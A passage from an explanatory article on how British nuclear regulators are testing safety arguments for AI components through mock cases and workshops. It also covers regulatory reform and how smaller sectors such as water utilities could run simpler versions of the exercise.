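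The route map has three overlapping phases, and Adelard places the nuclear industry early in the first, which is mainly research. In the second phase, within about one to five years, regulators would accept the first AI components for uses that need only low reliability. Critical systems, such as AI in control rooms, would come in the third, within about three to ten years. These dates depend on how much operators want AI and how quickly the research progresses.

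The reports support the pilot's conclusions, but they aren't an independent check, because Adelard also wrote the 2023 mock cases and helped run the workshops. As a consultancy that works on safety cases, it may also benefit from the further research it recommends.

### AI already in use at nuclear sites

In April 2024 ONR reported that it was already regulating early uses of AI, but that no one in Britain's civil nuclear sector had used AI for a critical safety or security function. Its 2026 report still describes only limited examples of AI in operation, in Britain or elsewhere, particularly for safety-related functions.

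One example is Neutron Enterprise at the Diablo Canyon power station in California. Gizmodo's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence Is Being Used* describes it as a tool that helps workers find information in millions of pages of technical reports and regulations. Its effect on safety is probably small and indirect because it doesn't run the plant, though a worker could make a mistake if the tool missed a document.

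There appears to be no public account of a regulator accepting an AI system on which nuclear safety directly depends. The British exercises therefore show how much of an assurance argument can be made on paper, but there is no operating record yet to compare it with.

### Too much process or too much uncertainty?

While ONR was preparing the second exercise, an independent taskforce was examining whether nuclear regulation had become too burdensome. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), the taskforce's chair told the prime minister that the system "punishes failure but cannot reward success" and puts process ahead of outcomes. The taskforce called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. It wanted the government, rather than individual regulators, to define how much risk is tolerable, and it wanted safety cases to be written for operators'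 own use again, rather than as paperwork for a regulator's approval.

The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026, and Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the government expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. In Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), ONR summarised the taskforce's central finding as being that the framework was "more process-heavy than the actual risks warranted".

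Fingleton's taskforce objected to measures out of proportion to the danger. It didn't intend to weaken safety, and its criticism is compatible with ONR's demand for tolerable risk. But nobody can estimate the danger from AI precisely enough to say what is proportionate. An operator can sometimes avoid this problem by making safety depend less on the AI's reliability. If a glovebox is strong enough, calculations of its strength could replace much of the evidence about the AI. The weld inspector has no such protection, so its operator still has to collect evidence on missed defects. The taskforce's review also excluded nuclear security, so it gives no guidance on how much security evidence is too much.

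The two positions are more likely to clash after approval. ONR suggests that operators start with strict controls and relax them as they gain experience. In a system that punishes only failure, nobody has much reason to remove a control, even one that has become useless. The operator could therefore agree in advance on the conditions for removing each control. For example, a radiographer might check the first 2,995 films the AI clears. If the radiographer finds no missed defects, the operator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one cleared film in 1,000 contains a defect the radiographer would have found. The radiographer could then check only a sample of the cleared films.

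### What can poorer sectors copy?

The government gave ONR £260,000 for the second project, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *ONR awarded £260,000 to develop AI capability in nuclear regulation*. Few water utilities or small railways could pay for a similar project, and even ONR is looking for cheaper formats because government grants don't always come when the industry needs them. One option is for companies to run the exercise themselves and invite regulators to discuss specific points.

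A small water utility that wants AI to set the chlorine dose in drinking water could do a basic version in a day. It could write one page on the purpose and the alternatives, outline the three claims from the mock cases, and invite its plant operators, an AI specialist and an engineer from a neighbouring utility to look for flaws in them. They would start by assuming that the AI outputs the worst possible dose. If the pump can't deliver a harmful amount, the utility has dealt with overdosing. Too little chlorine is also dangerous, so it would still need a separate sensor and alarm.

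Other advantages of the nuclear industry are harder to copy. Its plants already have several independent layers of protection, its few operators comply relatively well with the rules, and its regulators can refuse permission. Where regulation is weak, a proposal may meet the rules only because they require very little. The utility's approving authority would then have to decide how much risk is tolerable, preferably before the workshop, and find an outsider willing to say no.

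The workshop may well show that the AI isn't worth using, but a utility loses far less by learning this in a day than after buying the system. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which had been running sandboxes for three years, told ONR and the Environment Agency that many of the applications it examines fail.
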